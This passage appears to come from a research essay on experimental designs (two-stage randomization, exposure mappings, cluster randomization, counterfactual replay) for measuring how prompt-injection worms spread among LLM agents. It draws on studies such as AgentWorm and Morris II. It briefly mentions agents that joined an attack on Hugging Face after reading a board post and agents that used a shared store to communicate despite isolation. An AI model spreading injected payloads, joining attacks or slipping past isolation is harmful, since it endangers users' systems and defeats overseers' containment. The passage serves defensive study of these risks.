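AgentWorm's rates of 54% for web pages and 59% for direct messages can't separate the effect of the source from the effect of the text, because the web page was a fixed file while the infected agents wrote their own messages. Even with identical text, a web page and a message would differ in format. An experimenter could remove both differences by delivering the same words through the same channel and randomizing only whether the sender is labeled as a colleague or an outside service.

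The trial would need another group for Mind Viruses, because a document cannot answer a target's objections. Some targets could receive a fixed recording of an infected agent's side of an earlier conversation. If live agents infected more targets than recordings did, the difference would measure how much the agents' replies add.

### Groups with different numbers of seeds

The 400 agents never interact, so one agent's treatment cannot affect another's result. That makes the trial easy to analyse, but it covers only one step of transmission. To study outbreaks with randomized exposure, an experimenter has to let agents interact and still know which agents were exposed to what.

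*Toward Causal Inference With Interference* (Hudgens and Halloran, 2008) developed a framework for this problem in infectious diseases. It uses two-stage randomization, in which experimenters first randomly assign each group a share of members to treat, then randomly choose which members receive the treatment. In an outbreak experiment, the treatment is planting the payload.

Let *Ȳ*(1; *s*) be the average infection rate among seeded agents in groups where the experimenter seeds a share *s*, and *Ȳ*(0; *s*) the rate among the other agents in those groups. *Ȳ*(*s*) is the rate for all the agents together, and *s*′ is the share in the comparison groups. There are four effects:

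- Direct effect: DE(*s*) = *Ȳ*(1; *s*) − *Ȳ*(0; *s*)
- Indirect, or spillover, effect: IE(*s*, *s*′) = *Ȳ*(0; *s*) − *Ȳ*(0; *s*′)
- Total effect: TE(*s*, *s*′) = *Ȳ*(1; *s*) − *Ȳ*(0; *s*′)
- Overall effect: OE(*s*, *s*′) = *Ȳ*(*s*) − *Ȳ*(*s*′)

The total effect is the sum of DE(*s*) and IE(*s*, *s*′). Suppose a trial has 90 groups of 20 agents, 30 groups for each share, with these invented infection rates:

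| Share seeded | Seeded agents | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 4% |
| 10% | 90% | 24% |
| 50% | 92% | 64% |

The spillover effect is 20 points when the experimenter seeds a tenth of the group and 60 points when they seed half. It measures contagion because it compares unseeded agents that differ only in whether other agents in their group were seeded.

The direct effect falls from 66 points to 28 as the share of seeded agents rises, although the payload is just as potent. In the half-seeded groups, most of the unseeded agents catch the payload too, so they are a poor comparison for the seeded ones. A researcher who ran only those groups would report an effect of 28 points, when the total effect is 88. The overall effect in those groups is 74 points (78% − 4%).

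The framework assumes that agents in different groups don't affect one another, which is easy to arrange by running each group as a separate simulation. Researchers usually also assume that only the share of treated members matters, not which members are treated. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) explains that there would otherwise be too many possible indirect effects to estimate well. According to *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020), an assumption of this kind is also needed to get a valid estimate of the variance.

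The assumption suits Agent Smith, where anyone can meet anyone. It fails in the star-shaped town of Men and colleagues, where a seed at the centre reaches everyone and a seed at the edge has one neighbour. There the experimenter could also randomize the seed's position. The experimenter can also start many simulated groups as copies of one another and see directly how much their results vary.

Lee and Tiwari's towns would suit this design well, because each had one seed agent regardless of size. The seed was therefore 10% of a town of 10 but only 5% of a town of 20. Varying town size and the share of seed agents separately would show whether larger towns are really easier to infect.

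The design would also help with the Hugging Face attack, where how much the agents influenced one another can't be determined from the share that joined. In a contained copy of the task, an experimenter could surround one agent with scripted peers and randomize the share that announce they are attacking. Under the two sets of values used for the reflection problem, an agent that ignores its peers would join 90% of the time regardless of that share, while one that mostly follows them would join 9% of the time when no peers announce an attack and 54% of the time when half do.

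*Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* notes that two-stage trials in people are rarely conducted or justified. The ethical and practical obstacles are much smaller for simulated groups, which an experimenter can start and delete.

### Random seeds do not make exposure equally likely

Many agent networks don't divide into separate groups. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) develops a method for single networks and applies it to a programme against conflict among school students. The experimenters randomly chose schools, then students within them, and wanted to know whether the programme also changed the behaviour of the participants' friends.

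The method begins with an exposure mapping, a rule that turns the list of treated units into the exposure that each unit receives:

*D*ᵢ = *f*(**z**, *θ*ᵢ)

Here **z** lists which agents the experimenter seeded, *θ*ᵢ describes agent *i*'s links, and *D*ᵢ is agent *i*'s exposure. A simple mapping has three values: the agent is a seed, it has a seeded neighbour, or neither is true.

Even if every agent is equally likely to be a seed, agents with more neighbours are more likely to have a seeded neighbour. If the experimenter seeds each agent independently with a probability of 10%, an agent with two neighbours has a 19% chance of having at least one seeded neighbour (1 − 0.9²), and an agent with eight has a 57% chance.

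Suppose half the agents have eight neighbours and run a model that misbehaves 60% of the time, while the other half have two neighbours and run a model that misbehaves 5% of the time. Messages have no effect on either model. Excluding the seeds, 46% of the agents with a seeded neighbour misbehave, compared with 24% of the rest. Well-connected agents make up most of the exposed group, so the 22-point gap looks like contagion even though the seeds were chosen at random.

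Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. If π*ᵢ*(*d*) is the probability that agent *i* receives exposure *d*, *Y*ᵢ is 1 if the agent is infected and 0 otherwise, and *N* is the number of agents, the estimated infection rate under that exposure is

*μ̂*(*d*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *Y*ᵢ/π*ᵢ*(*d*), summed over the agents whose exposure was *d*

The estimated effect of exposure *d* compared with exposure *d*′ is

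*τ̂*(*d*, *d*′) = *μ̂*(*d*) − *μ̂*(*d*′)

An agent with an unlikely exposure gets more weight, because it represents similar agents that did not receive that exposure. In the example, an exposed agent with two neighbours gets three times the weight of one with eight. Both weighted rates then average 32.5%, and the false effect disappears.

In a large network, the probabilities can be hard to calculate exactly, but a computer can estimate them by redrawing the seeds many times and counting how often each agent receives each exposure. If the least likely exposure has a probability of 0.0005, Aronow and Samii calculate that about 10,600 redraws would keep the relative bias below half a percent. The redraws take little compute because no agent has to run.

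The correction depends on using the right mapping. A worm that makes two hops can infect an agent with no seeded neighbour, and the simple mapping would count that agent as unexposed. The comparison group would then contain infections that the seeds caused, so the estimated effect would be too small. *Design and analysis of experiments in networks* (Eckles, Karrer and Ugander, 2014) shows that when agents respond to their neighbours' last actions, an agent's behaviour at the third step can depend on the treatment of agents two links away, and the range widens by one link with each further step. To account for this, an experimenter could measure infection after a single exchange, or add a category for agents two links from a seed.

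This method would suit a platform like the one in Microsoft Research's test, where the agents already had links and reputations. Infecting randomly chosen agents on a closed copy of the platform could show whether an infected neighbour raises an agent's risk of infection. The weights would adjust for popular agents being easier to reach.

### Testing a defence on a whole network

An operator may have a different question: how many infections would a warning prevent if every agent had it? Eckles and colleagues define the average treatment effect for such cases as

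*τ* = (1/*N*) × Σ E[*Y*ᵢ(everyone treated) − *Y*ᵢ(nobody treated)]

where E is the expected value and the sum covers all *N* agents. Giving the warning to a random half of the agents can badly underestimate this effect. Suppose an agent's own warning lowers its risk by 10 points, and each of its ten neighbours' warnings lowers it by another 3, because a protected neighbour sends fewer infected messages. A warning for everyone would cut the risk by 40 points. But if chance assigns warnings one agent at a time, warned and unwarned agents have equally well-protected neighbours on average. The neighbours' contribution cancels out, and the trial reports only 10 points.

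Graph cluster randomization reduces this bias by assigning whole neighbourhoods. The experimenter divides the network into clusters and tosses a coin for each:

*Z*ᵢ = *W*₍C(*i*)₎

*C*(*i*) is the cluster that contains agent *i*, *W* is the result of that cluster's coin toss, and *Z*ᵢ is the treatment the agent receives. If seven of an agent's ten neighbours are in its cluster, they share its treatment, and the trial recovers 10 + 7 × 3 = 31 of the 40 points.

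Eckles and colleagues prove that clustering cannot increase the bias when treatment effects are additive in this way and all point in the same direction. The effects of a warning that brings an outbreak below its threshold would not be additive. In simulated networks of 1,000 people whose responses were also not additive, clustering still reduced the bias considerably, most of all when people influenced one another strongly and their contacts also knew each other. Clustering does make estimates less precise, because a network contains far fewer clusters than agents.

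Cluster randomization is mainly useful for live platforms, where there is only one network. In a laboratory, researchers can run the whole network with the warning and again without it, which is the comparison that defines *τ*.

### The receiver's susceptibility and the sender's infectiousness

An overall infection rate combines several effects that vaccine researchers separate. In *Study Designs for Evaluating Different Efficacy and Effectiveness Aspects of Vaccines*, Halloran, Struchiner and Longini (1997) distinguish effects on susceptibility, infectiousness and progression to disease. For agents, these correspond to effects on the chance of taking up a payload, of passing it on, and of showing the symptom while carrying it. AgentWorm's restriction on shell commands mainly affected progression. Other interventions affect only infectiousness. A transmission-blocking malaria vaccine, for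 example, doesn't protect the recipient but makes them less likely to infect mosquitoes.

Eck, Morozova and Crawford (2018), in *Randomization for the susceptibility effect of an infectious disease intervention*, use a model that combines susceptibility and infectiousness. In simplified notation, the risk that a healthy agent *j* becomes infected at a given moment is

risk*ⱼ* = *q*ⱼ × (*o* + Σ *g*ₖ)

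where *q*ⱼ is the receiver's susceptibility, *o* is the pressure of infection from outside the group, and *g*ₖ is the infectiousness of agent *k*. The sum covers the agents infected at that moment. A high *q* in every agent is shared susceptibility, *o* is common exposure, and the sum is the pressure of transmission.

Random assignment alone may not reveal how a treatment affects susceptibility, and can even get the direction of the effect wrong. Suppose agents are paired, and one agent in each pair, chosen at random, gets a security update. Outside sources infect 30% of agents without the update and 27% of those with it. Once infected, an agent without the update infects its partner 72% of the time, compared with 8% for an agent with it. Agents with the update therefore end up infected more often, even though it makes them less susceptible, because their partners are more contagious.

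Updated agents end up infected 43% of the time (0.27 + 0.73 × 0.30 × 0.72), and the others 32% of the time (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.27 × 0.08). Because every updated agent has a dangerous partner and every other agent has a nearly harmless one, the update seems to cause infection even though it protects the agent that has it. The four-group trial avoids this problem because every receiver in a group gets a fixed exposure.

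A protected sender can help others in two ways, as VanderWeele, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Halloran (2012), in *Components of the indirect effect in vaccine trials*, explain. It may avoid infection and so have nothing to pass on, or it may become infected but be less infectious. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) gives formulas for the two parts:

Contagion effect = E[*Y*₂(0, *Y*₁(1))] − E[*Y*₂(0, *Y*₁(0))]

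Infectiousness effect = E[*Y*₂(1, *Y*₁(1))] − E[*Y*₂(0, *Y*₁(1))]

*Y*₁(1) and *Y*₁(0) are the sender's infection outcomes with and without protection. *Y*₂ is the receiver's infection outcome. Its first argument sets whether the sender is as infectious as a protected agent (1) or an unprotected one (0), and its second is the sender's infection status.

Suppose an update reduces the sender's chance of infection from 80% to 50%, and an infected sender's chance of infecting the receiver from 90% to 40%. The receiver's risk falls by 52 percentage points, from 72% to 20%. The contagion effect accounts for 27 of those points, (0.8 − 0.5) × 0.9, and the infectiousness effect accounts for the other 25, 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.4).

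### Crossing sender and receiver models

AgentWorm couldn't separate susceptibility from infectiousness because the sender and receiver seem to have run the same model in every trial. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes how vaccine researchers compare contacts by whether the infected person, the exposed person or both were vaccinated. With agents, an experimenter can assign every combination of sender and receiver models. In the table below, the same-model rates are AgentWorm's for direct messages, and the mixed-model rates are invented.

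| Sender | Minimax receiver | Kimi receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | 96% | 40% |
| Kimi | 85% | 31% |

Minimax receivers become infected 55 percentage points more often than Kimi receivers, averaged over senders. Minimax senders succeed only 10 percentage points more often than Kimi senders, averaged over receivers. An operator would therefore gain much more by replacing vulnerable receivers than by replacing persuasive senders.

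The experimenter should plant the payload in the senders rather than wait for them to catch it. Some Kimi agents resist the worm, and those that catch it may be unusually compliant, so their messages may not be typical of Kimi agents. Planting removes this selection, although an agent with a planted payload may be more infectious than one that caught it.

For Thought Virus, the combinations would show whether a number carries its bias from one model to another. The most informative comparison is between same-model and mixed pairs. These average 63.5% and 62.5% in the table above, so sharing a model makes little difference there. If the bias depends on a shared model, crossing Qwen and Llama should produce a large gap between the two kinds of pair. The experimenter would also have to record separately whether each agent carries the number and whether it shows the bias.

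### Randomizing where the payload is stored

In Mind Viruses, agents infected 55% of targets when the payload was stored in their standing instructions and 17% when it was stored in another file. To measure how much of that gap the location causes, an experimenter could write the same payload into one of the two files, chosen at random, for each healthy agent, then send the agent to meet a new target. If the 38-point gap remained, moving suspicious text out of the standing instructions would be a good defence. If it shrank to 5 points, most of the original gap would have come from which agents chose which file, or from differences in the text they saved.

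Randomly assigning the Morris II worm to mailboxes of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 emails would show how fast retrieval declines as mailboxes grow. In Lee and Tiwari's simulated town, the experimenter could plant copies of the same payload with randomly assigned, fixed importance scores. Because the payload could no longer raise its own score, the results would separate the effect of retrieval from the effect of the payload's influence on the scoring model.

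### The closest experiment with AI agents

The nearest existing work is probably an experiment in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026). It switches interaction on and off while holding almost everything else fixed, though it does not use two-stage randomization or a payload. Each run had eight copies of one model. Half received one briefing on how to divide a budget, and half received another. In some runs the agents with the same briefing then talked for 30 rounds, and in others they did not talk. All the agents took a ten-question personality test before and after.

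Interaction increased the change in the agents' answers by 0.917 points in one budget scenario and 0.912 in the other. These are totals across five personality traits, so the average is about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale. In each scenario, Zheng and colleagues compare eight whole runs with interaction to five without, and the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

They also ran a control, similar to the document group in the four-group trial, in which agents wrote as much text as in the interacting runs but had no partner to read or answer. Their answers changed by 0.688 and 0.713 points more than those of agents that only read a briefing. Private writing therefore produced 75% to 78% of the shift seen in the interacting runs. The remaining 0.230 and 0.200 points could be due to chance.

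Zheng and colleagues conclude that social interaction makes copies stop being independent. There is good evidence that 30 rounds of conversation change an agent's later answers, but only weak evidence that the other agents cause the change. A long history in the prompt may be enough to cause it. Agents that shared a conversation were also only slightly alike. The correlation between them was at most 0.129, which gives a design effect of at most 1.9 for eight agents.

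### Replaying one conversation with a different message

A strong objection to all these designs is that agents can be replayed. Researchers randomize because they can observe only one outcome per person, but an experimenter can restore an agent to the moment before it read the payload and send it the placebo instead. This counterfactual replay shows both outcomes for the same agent, so the experimenter doesn't need a comparable one.

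Where replay works, it reveals things that a randomized trial cannot, such as whether the same agents would catch a payload from both a peer and a document. In the four-group trial, 44% of agents caught the payload from a peer and 40% from a document. The same 40% might react to both and another 4% only to a peer, or 44% might react only to a peer and a different 40% only to a document. The trial would give the same results either way. But if each agent met the payload in both forms, a defence that screened only documents would protect nobody in the first case and 40% of agents in the second.

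It is also more precise. If the first possibility is true, replaying 100 agents both ways would show about four whose results differ, all in the same direction. The margin of error would be roughly 4 points instead of 14, with fewer agents. (With only four differing results, even that margin is approximate.)

Replay works best when the experimenter runs the model locally, can save everything the agent uses, including its memory and files, and has the model always choose its most probable next word. Gu and colleagues' simulation came close to these conditions. The memory and files are needed because an earlier message can affect a later answer. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) treats such effects in conversations between users and models as spillover across time.

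In a group, the experimenter must also decide how to treat the other agents after replacing a message. If they respond freely, the two runs may soon differ in dozens of messages, and comparing them measures the total effect of the first message. Replaying the other agents' original messages word for word isolates its effect on one receiver. Eck and colleagues make the same distinction when they fix the infection history of a person's contacts or let it develop naturally.

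### Hosted models

Replay loses much of its advantage when the same prompt can produce different answers. Hosted models often choose words partly at random, and small differences in how servers process requests can change an answer even when that randomness is turned off. If an agent has a 44% chance of infection whichever of two messages it reads, running it once with each would give different results about half the time (2 × 0.44 × 0.56). A careless reader would then conclude that one of the messages had infected the agent or protected it.

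The experimenter then has to compare rates. Distinguishing 44% from 40% in one saved state would take about 2,400 runs of each message, as many as the randomized trial needed in each group. Saving many agents and running each a few times is usually better. This still removes the differences between agents but no longer shows both outcomes for any one of them.

Providers also update their models. Zheng and colleagues disclose that they requested "deepseek-chat" for their earlier DeepSeek runs with interaction and "deepseek-v4-flash" for the runs without it. They did not record the exact versions, so some of the difference between those runs might come from the model. They ran the Qwen model used for their main results on their own servers, so those results do not have this problem.

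If an experimenter runs every payload on Monday and every placebo on Friday, a model update on Wednesday could cause a difference that looks like infection. Randomizing the order of the runs prevents this, so a replay study of a hosted model needs randomization too.

Replay could still show how many agents would have taken part in the Hugging Face attack without reading the post that reported a way in, which METR's logs don't show. OpenAI could restore some of its agents to the moment before they read the post, then run them repeatedly with a version of the board that omits it, in a sealed copy of the environment with simulated targets. Experiments with scripted peers test how agents respond to artificial company, whereas replay would test the agents and messages from the actual event.

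### A fair comparison among unusual agents

Even when exposure to the payload is randomized, researchers still choose which agents to test. Randomizing messages among copies of one open model with no security settings gives a fair estimate for that kind of agent, but the estimate may be badly wrong for agents with sandboxes, human approval of outgoing messages or a more resistant model. Replay has the same limitation, because both versions of the conversation start from a state that arose in the laboratory.

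To make AgentWorm's results representative of OpenClaw, researchers would need a random sample of real installations. They could ask owners which model, permissions and settings they use, remove private information, and rebuild those agents on a closed testbed. Weighting the results by how common each configuration is would give a much better estimate of the risk than averaging five models equally.

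Such an estimate would soon be out of date, because owners change models and attackers choose payloads to suit whichever models are common. A comparison between two messages on the same agents is likely to stay accurate longer than an overall infection rate, but a new model could change that too.

### Cost

The four-group trial needs 400 agents. AgentWorm's factorial experiment had 2,250 trials, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* used 4,002 trial jobs to search for one payload. Adding a placebo and a document to experiments of that size would have taken little extra work.

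Groups require more model calls. The 90 groups of 20 would use 18,000 calls if each agent made one call in each of ten rounds. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues was similar in size. Its 16 interacting runs on the main model were designed to use 960 calls each, or about 15,400 in all.

Three runs in each of two conditions are too few to produce a statistically significant result. There are only 20 ways to divide the six results between the conditions, so even the most extreme outcome has a two-sided *p*-value of 0.10 in the exact test that Zheng and colleagues use. A result below 0.05 requires at least four runs per condition, and detecting most real effects will take more.

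Separate small experiments would take less computation than one experiment combining every extension. Five sender models, five receiver models, three shares of seeded agents and two storage places make 150 combinations, or 7,500 trials at 50 trials per combination, and testing the share of seeded agents means running a whole group in each trial. The document condition would also need only the five receiver models, because documents have no sender.

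### Containment

Randomized exposure means deliberately infecting agents, so the experiment must not be able to reach real mailboxes, accounts or websites. Experimenters can simulate the tools, use fake credentials, limit the number of messages and erase the agents' memories afterwards. They should treat shared software stores and folders as links between agents, since OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents used one as a message board.

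Containment also helps avoid underestimating the effect of exposure. If one in ten placebo agents encountered the payload through a shared folder, that group's infection rate would rise from 4% to about 8%, and the measured effect would fall from 40 points to 36.

Experimenters can answer many questions without a live outbreak by saving an infected agent's message, inspecting it, and delivering it to one isolated receiver. If that receiver becomes infected, they can deliver its message to another receiver in a new environment. This measures each hop without giving the payload a way to spread by itself, but it misses effects that depend on many agents acting at once.

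Replacing the harmful symptom with a harmless one, such as creating an empty file with a distinctive name, makes an accident less serious. But models that refuse a harmful instruction may accept a harmless one, so infection rates could be higher than for a real attack. The experimenter could estimate that difference by randomly assigning some isolated receivers to get a harmful instruction, with all their tools simulated.
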